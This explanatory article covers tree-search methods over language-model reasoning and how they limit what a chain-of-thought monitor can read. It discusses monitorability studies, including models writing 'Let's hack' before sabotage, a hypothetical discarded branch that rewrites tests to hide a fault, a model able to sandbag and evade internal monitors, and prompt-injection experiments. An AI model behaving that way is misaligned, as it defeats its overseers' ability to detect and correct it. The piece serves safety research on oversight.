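# How tree search over a language model's reasoning steps affects what an overseer can see

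## What is tree search over reasoning steps, and what can an overseer read?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. Since the early 2020s, developers have had these models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer a question or take an action. In the simplest case, the chain of thought is a single text that runs from beginning to end.

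In tree search, a program asks the model for several possible next steps, gets a score for each, continues from the best and drops the others, repeating this until it reaches an answer. The system then returns one line of reasoning, or only the answer. Companies and researchers who supervise AI systems have come to rely on reading chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. With tree search, it is less clear which text they are reading and how much of the model's output it includes.

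### From a chain to a tree

In the Game of 24, a player gets four numbers, for example 4, 9, 10 and 13, and has to make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing them, using each exactly once. A model that works in a single chain might write 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10; then 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6; then 4 × 6 = 24. If it starts with 4 + 9 = 13 instead, it has 10, 13 and 13 left, which can't make 24, so a chain that continues without going back will end in a wrong answer.

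*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on a hundred of the harder games. Single chains of thought solved 4% of them, and around 60% of the chains had already failed at the first equation. Tree search with the same model solved 74%.

A *thought*, in their terms, is one step that the search treats as a unit. In this game it is an equation; in a crossword it can be a couple of words, and in a writing task a paragraph. A *node* is the problem together with the thoughts that lead to one point in the tree. The *generator* is the model call that writes candidate thoughts from a node, a step called *expansion*. The *evaluator* is the model or scoring function that judges nodes. Yao and colleagues also used GPT-4 for this, prompting it to try a few quick calculations and then label the node "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". An ordinary program runs the search and determines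 which reasoning continues, but writes none itself. It calls the generator and the evaluator, keeps the nodes still open for expansion (the *frontier*), and drops the rest (*pruning*).

In a small example, the program prompts the model for three thoughts at every node and keeps the best two nodes after each step.

1. From the four starting numbers the generator writes 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 + 9 = 13. The evaluator labels the third "impossible" and the program drops it.
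2. The two remaining nodes yield three thoughts each. One of the six is 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10 and leads nowhere. The program keeps the two nodes that have 4 and 6 left over.
3. Those two again yield three thoughts each, and 4 × 6 = 24 turns up under both.

The generator has now written 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 equations. The system returns one sequence of three equations, the *returned path*. The other generated thoughts and sequences are *discarded branches*. They include a second correct solution that used the same subtractions in the opposite order.

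### Five things an overseer might have in hand

An *overseer* is the person or organisation responsible for noticing misbehaviour, and a *monitor* is the model or human reader the overseer uses to inspect reasoning and actions. What the monitor can notice depends first on what it receives, and for a tree search there are five main possibilities.

| The overseer has | What it contains | In the example |
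|---|---|---|
| The full search log | Every prompt, thought, score and decision | All 15 equations, the evaluator's trial sums and labels, and a record of which nodes the program kept |
| The surviving frontier | The nodes the search still holds when it stops, each with the thoughts that lead to it | Two routes to 24, three equations each |
| The returned path | The thoughts that lead to the answer given | 13 − 9 = 4; 10 − 4 = 6; 4 × 6 = 24 |
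| A summary | A shorter retelling of the returned path | "Make a 4 and a 6, then multiply them" |
| The answer or action alone | No reasoning | (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24 |

The failed opening, 4 + 9 = 13, appears only in the full log. Its absence from the returned path hardly matters in arithmetic. But suppose the task is to repair a faulty program, and one discarded thought proposes rewriting the tests to hide the fault. An overseer who sees only the returned path would see an honest repair and no sign of the other plan. Only someone who reads the log could ask whether that plan is worrying.

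Yao and colleagues listed interpretability as a benefit of their method because the intermediate results are readable language rather than token values, but they did not test this claim. They published the logs of their runs, so anyone can read those experiments in full. The benefit depends on access to the log, since a user who receives only the answer learns no more about the reasoning from a tree than from a chain.

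### Why overseers read reasoning

An overseer often can't tell from an action alone what the model intended, and may notice a harmful action too late. Text the model writes before acting can reveal its intention. The best-known statement of this case is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. It cites models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so, and an agent that explained a bank transfer by saying it was following instructions on a website.

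Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect such text. The first is necessity. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers in order. A result formed in a late layer can reach the early layers only through a written token, which the model takes in when it produces the next one. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. The second reason is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, which the researchers call propensity. They consider monitoring that relies on this tendency useful but not robust.

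The paper acknowledges gaps in the argument from necessity. Even if some reasoning must appear in the text, the incriminating part may not, and some dangerous acts may need little reasoning. The text can also become less useful for monitoring, for example if developers reward chains of thought for looking acceptable, if large-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward) pulls the text away from ordinary language, or if new architectures let models reason at length without writing. The paper therefore recommends that developers measure how well chains of thought can be monitored, publish the results, and consider them when training and deploying models, with monitoring as one safeguard among several.

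By inference, the necessity argument carries over fairly well to a tree when the question is how the system computed its answer. In *Tree of Thoughts*, the generator works at each node from the problem and the thoughts on the path to that node, so the returned path should contain the serial steps behind the answer. The argument helps much less in explaining why the system gave this answer rather than another, because the evaluator's text and the program's decisions determined that, and the path includes neither.

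### How researchers measure monitorability

*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can identify a property of a system's behaviour from the evidence it is given. It depends on both the monitor and the system. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggests in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that measuring monitorability could show how much monitoring a powerful agent needs, and what kind.

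The broadest set of measurements comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI. OpenAI's account of the study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), describes 13 evaluations of three kinds in 24 environments.

*Intervention* tests change one thing in the model's input, such as adding a hint to a question, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the behaviour changed. *Process* tests use problems with only a few valid solution routes, which human experts list in advance, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took. *OwlSight* (2026), which presents a monitor for reasoning traces, gives an example from a science test in which the monitor should find that the trace applies the Pauli exclusion principle but not the binomial theorem. In *outcome-property* tests, the monitor has to use the reasoning or the actions to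 predict something that researchers can establish independently, such as whether a model cheated on a coding task.

OpenAI plots the results as g-mean², which is the share of true cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. Flagging everything scores 0, and tossing a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The study compares monitors that see only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or all of these. Monitoring the chain of thought worked substantially better than monitoring actions and outputs alone in almost every setting tested. Most of the leading models were fairly monitorable. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can see a model's reasoning about pleasing the user.

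Longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor. To separate this effect from that of model size, the researchers trained a family of models whose initial training compute spanned two orders of magnitude, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could be about as capable as a larger model at low effort, and was easier to monitor. It also needed more computation to run, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be noise.

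The finding concerns longer chains that the monitor gets to read, so it doesn't show that tree search helps an overseer, even though tree search also uses more computation and produces more text. In the worked example, the model wrote fifteen equations but the returned path had three, the same number as a successful single chain, so an overseer who sees only that path has no more to read than before.

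The researchers also questioned the model after it had answered, with its original reasoning still in view. They asked things like "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the new chain of thought. This improved monitorability on average across the whole suite and four OpenAI models, most of all where the first round of reasoning had been short. Asking repeatedly and showing the monitor every follow-up chain of thought improved it further. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the follow-up answers, so much of the useful information was in the reasoning rather than the answers. OpenAI calls these results preliminary because it tried only a few forms of question.

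*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies these tests to another model, estimates the rates behind its intervention scores from 30 responses with the change and 30 without. If a model picks the hinted answer 24 times with the hint and 12 times without it, the hint accounts for about half of the 24, but no one can tell which half. For this reason, *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) argues that a higher detection score doesn't necessarily mean better detection of the answers the hint caused.

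A more serious reservation is that newer models can be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths, even for monitors with the full context, so longer reasoning does not make up for the decline. The 2025 results are still good evidence that reasoning text can help a monitor, but they are a poor guide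 to how much it helps with the newest models.

### One trace or several

Nearly all of this work gives the monitor one linear trace. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) state this assumption in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. In their setup, a prompt X leads to a chain of thought Z, X and Z together lead to an output O, and the monitor tries to predict some property Y of O. They prove that reading Z as well as X raises an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2·I(Y;Z|X)), where I(Y;Z|X) is the information Z carries about Y beyond what X already gives.

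Tree search puts a selection between the model's writing and Z. Call the full log T. The returned path is a part of T, so it cannot carry more information about Y than T does:

I(Y;Z|X) ≤ I(Y;T|X)

This follows by calculation and holds for any search. An ideal monitor that reads the log does at least as well as one that reads only the returned path, and may do better. The size of the gain depends on what the discarded branches contain, which the inequality does not determine. An overseer may also want to know about the search itself, such as whether a harmful plan came up at any point, and the output may not be enough to tell.

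*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports that current monitoring systems often perform better when they see less of an agent's reasoning and actions. So although the five levels are ordered from most evidence to least, detection rates may not follow the same order.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, break chain-of-thought monitoring into five conditions. The reasoning must exist and be necessary for complex tasks, be readable, reflect the actual computation, let a monitor catch harm, and reveal something that actions alone do not. They set aside whether the monitor covers all the relevant traffic. For a single chain, coverage is mostly a practical matter of running the monitor everywhere. For a tree search, coverage comes before the other conditions, because a monitor can't use a thought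 it never receives, even if that thought is readable and accurately reflects the computation.

None of these studies gives a monitor the discarded branches of a search. OpenAI's repeated follow-up questions supply several chains of thought, but all continue from one finished trace. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a test with branches in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, a study of prompt injection, where a third party plants an instruction in material that an AI agent reads. They replayed each episode up to the moment the agent read the planted instruction, then ran the rest several times. For the model Qwen3-8B without written reasoning, 91% of the variance in whether the agent obeyed was already fixed at that moment. With reasoning turned on, the share fell to 62%, and much more depended on what the agent wrote next. Across the agents and task sets, two runs of the same task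 with reasoning on agreed in only 65% to 94% of cases, so one trace can be an unreliable guide to what the agent would do on another run.

Jia and colleagues also built a "lookahead" monitor. It samples four continuations from a given point in the agent's reasoning, a judge model checks whether the actions in each follow a planted instruction, and the monitor's score is the average. They compared it with monitors that read only the reasoning written so far, measuring each against an estimate of what that reasoning already determined. Monitors built on cheaper models fell significantly short of the estimate in all 15 comparisons, and those built on stronger models did in 3 of 18. The lookahead monitor, with GPT-5 as the judge, never did, even though its judge did not know which instruction the attacker had planted and the other monitors did. The researchers call the result exploratory because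 they added this monitor after seeing their first results. The result is encouraging for sampling more than one future, but the researchers drew the four continuations for the monitor, no evaluator chose among them, and the judge saw the tool calls in each one but not the reasoning that led to them.

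## How does the search decide which steps are expanded, kept and returned?

The search program's settings determine how large a thought is, how many candidates the model writes at each node, how the evaluator scores them and which node the program expands next. They therefore also determine how much of the model's writing is left out of the returned path. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as a model that proposes next steps and a controller that decides whether to commit to one, check it, branch, go back or decline to answer. In a tree search, the program and the evaluator together are the controller.

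Yao and colleagues treated each of these choices separately in *Tree of Thoughts*, and most later methods change only one or two of them.

### The choices in Tree of Thoughts

The designer first splits the problem into thoughts. Each thought has to be large enough for the evaluator to tell whether it helps, which usually rules out a single token, and small enough for the model to write several good and different versions of it, which rules out a whole book. The Game of 24 takes three steps when each thought is one equation. In Yao and colleagues' creative writing task, the model first wrote a short plan and then a passage that followed it.

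The program can get candidates by sending the same prompt several times and relying on random sampling to produce different answers. This suits long thoughts such as plans, because two independently written paragraphs are rarely the same. Short thoughts often repeat, so for equations and crossword words Yao and colleagues asked for a list of candidates in one reply, which kept the earlier proposals in the model's context as it wrote the next.

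Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a community walk-through of the method, reproduces the list prompt for the Game of 24. The prompt shows eight possible next steps for the numbers 2, 8, 8 and 14, then gives the new numbers for the model to continue the pattern. This prompt can still produce duplicates. In the walk-through's run on 1, 1, 1 and 8, four of GPT-4's first seven proposals left the same three numbers, 1, 1 and 8.

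The evaluator can score each node separately, as in the Game of 24, where the program sampled a label three times per thought. It can also compare all the candidates and vote for the most promising. Yao and colleagues used voting for the writing task because comparing the coherence of two passages is easier than grading one in isolation.

In a logged run from the Hugging Face walk-through, votes decided which texts the program kept and which it discarded. The model wrote five plans, which received 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 votes, and the program kept the fifth. From that plan the model wrote five passages, which received 3, 0, 0, 0 and 2 votes. The program printed only the first passage, so the reader sees one of the ten texts and not the plan behind it. If one vote had gone to the fifth passage instead of the first, the program would have printed the fifth.

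In the official code, available on PyPI as *tree of thoughts llm*, the person running the search uses command-line settings to choose whether steps are generated as independent samples or as a list, whether they are evaluated by single scores or by votes, how many times to prompt for generation and for evaluation, and how many nodes to keep per step. Working out what share of the reasoning a returned path represents requires those settings as well as the path.

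### Breadth-first search, counted on one game

The first worked example used *breadth-first* search, which goes through the tree one depth at a time. The program keeps the *b* best nodes at each depth (two in that example) and deletes the rest. The search never returns to a deleted node, even if all the nodes it kept later fail. Many papers call this version *beam search* and call *b* the beam width.

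Take the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 again, this time with eight proposals per node and *b* = 5. The model might open with these eight equations:

- 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10
- 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13
- 13 − 10 = 3, which leaves 3, 4 and 9
- 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13
- 9 − 4 = 5, which leaves 5, 10 and 13
- 10 − 9 = 1, which leaves 1, 4 and 13
- 13 − 4 = 9, which leaves 9, 9 and 10
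- 4 × 9 = 36, which leaves 10, 13 and 36

Only the first three can still reach 24, so even a perfect evaluator would have to fill the other two of its five places with dead ends.

The five surviving nodes yield 40 proposals, eight each, and at least 16 of those continue from a dead end. The program again keeps five nodes, which yield another 40 equations. It returns the path to the best-scoring result, perhaps the same three equations as before. The log may well contain another correct solution: 13 − 10 = 3, 9 − 3 = 6, 4 × 6 = 24.

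Li (2026), in *Chain-in-Tree*, gives a general formula for this count. With *k* candidates per node, a beam width of *B* and *D* steps, the total is

C(D) = Σ k · min(B, kᵗ), summed over t = 0, 1, …, D − 1

The term min(B, kᵗ) is the number of nodes available for expansion at depth *t*. It starts at one, because the tree has a single root, and can't exceed *B*. For this game the sum is 8 × 1 + 8 × 5 + 8 × 5 = 88. The system returns 3 of the 88 thoughts, or 3.4%. In a longer search with the same settings, the share would fall towards 1/(8 × 5), or 2.5%, because each extra step adds 40 thoughts to the log and one to the returned path.

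Li counts one model call per candidate. When the model writes its proposals as a list, the same 88 thoughts take only 11 generator calls, one at the root and five at each of the next two depths. With three evaluations per thought, the evaluator writes 264 outputs, which an overseer may never see.

The figure of 88 is calculated from assumed settings, and real runs will vary. The calculation is least realistic at the last step, because two remaining numbers allow at most six different results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients). At least two of every eight final proposals must therefore be repeats or mistakes.

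Yao and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 74% of problems with a search that kept five nodes per step (*b* = 5), 45% with a search that kept one (*b* = 1), and 4% with single chains. With *b* = 1 and eight proposals, the formula gives 24 thoughts, of which the system returns 3, or 12.5%. The wider search was more accurate, but the visible share of its thoughts was only about a quarter as large.

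### Depth-first search and the crossword runs

In depth-first search, the program follows the most promising candidate, then the most promising candidate below that one, and so on as far as it can. If a node's score is at or below a set threshold, the program prunes the node and all its possible continuations. It then *backtracks*, returning to the parent node and trying the next candidate there.

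Yao and colleagues used this on 20 small crosswords, each a five-by-five grid with ten clues. At every node, the program prompted GPT-4 five times for words to fill in next and sorted the suggestions by the confidence GPT-4 gave them. The evaluator then judged whether a word could still fit each unfilled clue. If it rated any clue "impossible", the program pruned the node. The program stopped after 100 steps and returned the deepest grid it had reached, or the earliest if several were equally deep.

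This search got 60% of the words right and solved 4 of the 20 puzzles. The researchers then changed one part at a time:

| Version of the search | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 60% | 4 of 20 |
| Output the best grid explored | 67.5% | 7 of 20 |
| No pruning | 41.5% | 1 of 20 |
| No backtracking | 20% | 1 of 20 |

For the second version, the researchers used the known solutions to pick the best grid the search had visited, which no real system could do. This showed that the search had filled in three more puzzles correctly but returned a different grid for each. Returning the deepest grid was a crude rule, and it left the correct grids among the discarded branches.

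The run without pruning reached a correct grid in four puzzles but returned only one of those grids. The original search had failed to solve three of the four puzzles within its 100 steps. These crosswords contain rare and obsolete words, and GPT-4 sometimes judged a correct word impossible because it didn't recognise it. Pruning still helped overall, since without it the program spent its steps on hopeless grids. An overseer can't tell from a returned path whether GPT-4's judgments were right in that search.

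The version without backtracking kept filling in the most promising clue for up to 20 steps and could overwrite earlier words. It resembles a breadth-first search with *b* = 1. Its 20% score is the clearest result in the table, although there were 20 puzzles, so each one changes the puzzle score by five percentage points.

### Best-first search and Monte Carlo tree search

Best-first search ignores depth. At each turn the program looks at every unexpanded node anywhere in the tree and expands the one with the highest score. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, write the rule as

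i = argmax v(sⱼ), over all unexpanded nodes sⱼ

where *v* is the evaluator's score and *i* is the node the program picks. The model then writes *N* candidate next steps from that node. They abbreviate this as BFS, which elsewhere usually means breadth-first search, so the abbreviation alone doesn't identify the method.

Under this rule the program deletes nothing. A low-scoring node stays on the frontier until the search ends, and the program may return to it if the other nodes on the frontier score worse. Nodes go unused because they never reach the top of the queue.

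A* search, an older method, ranks nodes by the cost of the path so far plus an estimate, *h*(*n*), of the remaining cost. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey, notes that A* is guaranteed to find the best solution, if one exists, provided that *h* never overestimates the remaining cost. A program that finds routes on a map can meet this condition by using straight-line distance as *h*. No one has a comparable bound for how far a half-finished argument is from its conclusion, so A* has no such guarantee when *h* is a language model's score.

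Monte Carlo tree search gets round this by estimating the value of a step from experience. Rémi Coulom introduced it for computer Go, and it later became a core part of AlphaGo. The version for language models has no opponent and looks for one good sequence of steps. It repeats four phases:

1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, the program follows the most attractive step at each node until it reaches the edge of the tree.
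2. *Expansion.* The model writes new candidate steps there.
3. *Simulation.* From a new node the model continues to an answer, and the program scores the outcome. This trial continuation is called a *rollout*.
4. *Backpropagation.* The program passes the score back up the path and updates the record of every node on it.

In the selection phase the program chooses the step *a* from node *s* that maximises

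Q(s,a) + c · √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) )

Q(s,a) is the estimated future reward from taking step *a*. In the simplest version, it is the average score of the attempts that took that step. N(s) is the number of times the program has visited the node, and N(s,a) is the number of times it has taken step *a* from that node. The fraction under the root is large for steps the program has rarely tried, so the second term is a bonus for exploring them. The constant *c* sets the size of that bonus.

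Suppose the program has visited a node ten times. It took step A eight times with an average score of 0.6, and step B twice with an average of 0.5. With *c* = 1, A gets 0.6 + √(2.30/8) = 1.14 and B gets 0.5 + √(2.30/2) = 1.57, so the program takes B. With *c* = 0.1, the totals are 0.65 and 0.61, so it takes A. Changing *c*, a program setting, changes which line of reasoning continues, even though the model, the thoughts and the scores are the same.

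The bonus also keeps the program from permanently ruling out a step. Each visit to the node raises ln N(s), while N(s,a) stays the same for a step that isn't chosen, so that step's bonus grows until the program tries it again or stops searching. When the search ends, implementations commonly return the path with the most visits or the highest value.

Li points out that rollouts, which are simulated continuations, don't become nodes in the tree. A developer who saves the finished tree with all its scores would still lose the rollouts. An overseer could read them only in a log of every model call.

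There can be a lot of this text. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a shorter and newer survey by the same group, give typical settings of 16 to 128 rollouts and depths of 8 to 20 steps for mathematics and logic, and 16 to 64 rollouts for code. The survey also describes variations that affect what there is to read:

- Some systems make each node a complete solution, and each branch a rewrite of an earlier one. The "path" is then a series of drafts, and the user may get only the last.
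- Some systems replace the model's written judgement with a trained evaluator. A *process reward model* scores intermediate steps and an *outcome reward model* scores finished answers. If the evaluator outputs only a number, even a full log contains no reason for the decision.
- Backpropagation can use the average of the scores below a node, the maximum or the minimum. Code generators often use the maximum, so one program that passes its tests can carry a whole branch. Systems that retrieve documents often use the minimum, so one weak link can sink it.

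### Trees that branch only at the root

Two common ways of using extra computation can also be described as tree searches in which every branch leaves from the root and each thought is a whole solution. In *best-of-n*, the model writes *n* complete chains from the same prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. In *majority voting*, also called self-consistency, the model also writes *n* complete chains, but the program compares only their final answers and returns the most common. With one step and *n* candidates, Li's formula gives *n*.

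| Strategy | What the model generates | What the program keeps | What the system returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | One chain | The chain | The chain |
| Best-of-n | *n* complete chains | All of them until scoring | The highest-scoring chain |
| Majority voting | *n* complete chains | All of them until the count | The most common answer |
| Breadth-first | Candidates from up to *b* nodes per step | The *b* best nodes at each depth | The path to the best final node |
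| Depth-first | Candidates from one node at a time | The current path and its untried alternatives | A finished path, or the deepest one reached |
| Best-first | Candidates from the top-scoring open node | Every unexpanded node | A high-scoring finished path |
| Monte Carlo | Candidates at the edge of the tree, plus rollouts | The tree, with visit counts and values | The most visited or highest-valued path |

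Majority voting selects an answer rather than a reasoning path. If 20 of 32 chains agree on an answer, they may have reached it in 20 different ways. A system that shows one of these chains picks it in a separate step, which plays no part in choosing the answer.

Voting also can't correct every error, however many chains are sampled. Cai and colleagues distinguish random error, which averages out over repeated attempts, from systematic error, which all the attempts share. In the Game of 24, for example, GPT-4's single chains succeeded only 4% of the time, and a majority vote over 100 chains raised that to only 9%. At least one of the 100 chains was correct in 49% of games, so in many games a correct answer was outvoted.

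Wang and colleagues compared the strategies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a version of Llama 3 8B that they had fine-tuned for the task. The table below shows how much each strategy gains and how much text it generates. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the system returns one solution of ordinary length, about 80 tokens.

| Method | Problems solved | Tokens written per problem | Share returned |
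|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 65.7% | 80 | 100% |
| Majority voting | 75.3% | 830 | – |
| Best-of-n | 81.9% | 830 | 10% |
| Beam search | 82.8% | 1,550 | 5% |
| Best-first | 82.4% | 2,470 | 3% |
| Monte Carlo | 83.8% | 10,700 | 0.7% |

Best-of-n achieves most of the improvement, and Monte Carlo tree search solves only about two more problems per hundred while generating nearly thirteen times as much text. On harder competition problems, with a different model, Monte Carlo tree search solved 37.4% using an average of 59,000 tokens per problem, while a vote weighted by the evaluator's scores solved 37.2% using 2,440. These models are small by current standards, and their accuracies will have dated faster than the ratios between methods. The ratios matter more for an overseer because they show that two systems with nearly the same success rate can differ more than tenfold in how much text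 the overseer doesn't see.

The 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues finds tree search most effective where a program can check the result reliably, as with numerical answers or unit tests (small programs that check whether code works). In those areas, researchers using methods based on Monte Carlo search routinely report gains of 10 to 40% over a single chain. Wei and colleagues also ask researchers to report computation in a standard form, since readers often can't compare how much two published searches used.

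### What newer methods changed

Much of the recent work tries to get the same accuracy from a smaller tree. Wang and colleagues traced the wasted computation to two faults. They call the first *over-exploration*, in which the model writes equivalent candidates, such as "3 + 4 = 7" and "4 + 3 = 7", and the program expands both as separate steps. The share of duplicates grows as the program requests more candidates per node. With five or ten candidates, best-first search used three to nine times as many tokens as a single chain, and going from five to ten improved accuracy by only half a percentage point.

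*Under-exploration* comes from unreliable scores. When Wang and colleagues scored ten correct solutions to the same problem, the scores varied widely, most of all on hard problems. A change of phrasing alone could lower a score. A program that always follows the top score therefore jumps between lines of reasoning and leaves many promising ones unfinished. An overseer reading the log of such a search would find a lot of reasoning that breaks off before its direction is clear.

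To handle duplicates, they convert each new node's reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, group nodes with similar lists, and treat each group as one node. They had to train the grouping model further because the original often missed differences between numbers in the text, a serious fault in arithmetic. To steady the scores, they changed how they trained the evaluator and averaged several evaluators. With both remedies, best-first search's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.4% to 85.2%, while its output fell from 2,470 tokens to 870. Monte Carlo search improved to 85.3% with 2,600 tokens, about a quarter of the original amount.

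By the same rough calculation as before, the returned share in best-first search would rise from 3% to about 9%, an unintended gain in visibility. Wang and colleagues judged whether two thoughts were equivalent for solving the problem. A possible drawback is that two thoughts could propose the same action for different reasons, and a program that groups them may continue from only one.

Li's Chain-in-Tree saves computation by checking before each expansion whether to branch. Most tree searches branch at every step, even a trivial one, and have been 10 to 20 times slower than simpler prompting in published comparisons. In the direct version of the check, the model writes one candidate step and an evaluator model judges whether alternatives are needed. If not, the program adds the candidate to the path and moves on. In the version based on agreement, the model writes several candidates, another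 model call groups those with the same meaning, and the program branches only if no group contains at least half of the candidates.

The direct check cut running time by 75 to 85% across two sets of mathematics problems and three existing search methods, often with little or no loss of accuracy. Li also proves that the direct check never increases the number of generator calls. The version based on agreement usually saved a similar amount of time, but it took longer than ordinary search in one to four of the 14 settings, depending on how it grouped the candidates. A few problems with extremely long reasoning steps caused these slowdowns. Li tested mainly on problems whose answer is a single number, where routine steps are fairly easy to recognise.

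If the check classified the opening step in the Game of 24 example as routine, the model would write 1 thought at the root, 8 from the single node that follows and 40 from the best five after that. The total would fall from 88 thoughts to 49, and the share of thoughts returned would rise to 6.1%. At a routine step, the direct check produces no alternatives for anyone to read, while the agreement check produces several and the program keeps one.

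*Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) branches partway through the reasoning instead of starting every chain at the beginning, as majority voting does. The model first writes one seed path of up to 2,048 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. The program then finds the point where the model was least confident, judging by the probabilities of its ten most likely tokens, and samples 32 continuations from there. A majority vote among these continuations decides the answer.

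Across three models and three sets of difficult questions, Fork-Think used between 3% and 30% fewer tokens than ordinary majority voting over 32 chains. Accuracy was mostly similar or better. On one set of competition problems, for example, Qwen3-8B scored 81.8% with Fork-Think and 80.1% with majority voting, and Fork-Think used 30% fewer tokens. The one clear loss was on graduate-level science questions, where a DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.1%. In further tests, forking later could give substantially better results than branching at the start.

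After a late fork, all 32 continuations share the same opening text, so a monitor has to read it only once, and whatever it finds there applies to every vote. If the model misreads the question in that opening, the 32 votes are much less independent than they look. The program uses the seed path to look for a fork and then discards everything after that point, so whatever answer the model was heading towards when it wrote without interruption gets no vote.

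## Does the order of traversal change the steps the model writes?

In most of the searches described so far, the order of traversal changes which nodes the search reaches but not the text the model writes at a given node. A monitor tested on breadth-first logs should therefore work as well on any given thought in depth-first logs, though it will receive different thoughts. If order also changed the text at a node, the monitor might fail on depth-first logs even where both sets of logs contain the same nodes.

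### Why order leaves the text at a node alone

Yao and colleagues write the generator as G(p, s, k), where p is the language model, k is the number of candidates and s is the node. The formula has no term for when the program expands the node or for what it has found on other branches. The argument from there is short:

1. The model's probabilities for the next token depend on its weights, which stay fixed during the search, and on the text in the prompt.
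2. At node s, the prompt contains the problem, the thoughts above s and some standing instructions.
3. Two programs that arrive at s by different routes through the tree therefore send the same prompt, and their candidates come from the same probability distribution.

Two draws from the same distribution can still differ by chance. The program can remove this source of difference by giving each node its own random seed, a number that fixes the sampler's draws. It could compute the seed from the node's position, such as "second child of the first child of the root". Breadth-first and depth-first search then send the same prompt with the same seed at the root, so they get the same candidates. Each candidate becomes a node with its own seed, so its children also match, and so on down the tree. The model therefore writes identical text at every node both searches reach, and the order determines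 only which nodes the program generates.

Each node needs its own random seed, the same in both searches. With one seed per run, the sampler's random draws go to whichever node comes next, so the model soon writes different text at the same nodes when the order changes. These differences are due to chance and would average out over many runs, but someone comparing two logs could mistake them for an effect of order.

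*AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a working system with some of these properties. The system adapts the search used by the game-playing program AlphaZero to language models. Once it expands a node, the node's children stay fixed, and later searches on the same problem reuse them. In one setting, the system erases the values and visit counts between searches but keeps the tree, so the second search chooses again among steps the model has already written.

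In their experiments, traversal order makes no difference when the program looks for only one path, because breadth-first, depth-first and basic Monte Carlo search all reduce to following the highest-valued child at each step. The three searches averaged 369, 369 and 371 tokens per problem on the Game of 24, and 485, 486 and 486 on GSM8K. These near-identical counts are consistent with the searches following the same path, although they can't confirm that the words were the same.

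### What three expansions uncover

Suppose the model writes two thoughts at every node. The root's children are A and B, A's children are AA and AB, and so on. The program always tries the first child before the second and can expand at most three nodes.

| Order | Nodes expanded | Thoughts written |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | Root, A, B | A, B, AA, AB, BA, BB |
| Depth-first | Root, A, AA | A, B, AA, AB, AAA, AAB |

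With a fixed seed at each node, the four thoughts that appear in both logs are identical word for word. Each log also has two thoughts that the other lacks. A proposal to tamper with a test would therefore appear only in the breadth-first log if the model made it at BA, and only in the depth-first log if the model made it at AAA. With no limit on expansions and a tree three thoughts deep, both programs would make seven expansions and write the same fourteen thoughts in a different order.

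Order also changes how many early and late thoughts a log contains, so comparing total counts of suspicious plans can mislead an overseer. Suppose 1% of first thoughts, 2% of second thoughts and 5% of third thoughts contain a suspicious plan. The breadth-first log has two first thoughts and four second thoughts, so the expected number of suspicious plans is 2 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.02 = 0.10. The depth-first log has two of each, which gives 2 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.16. On average, an overseer would find 60% more suspicious plans under depth-first search, even though the model is no more likely to write one at any given node.

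### How limits and stopping rules make order matter

Real searches nearly always stop before uncovering the whole tree, and the details of the limit can affect the result. In Yao and colleagues' crossword runs, when several grids tied for deepest, the search returned the one it found first, so the order of exploration alone decided the answer.

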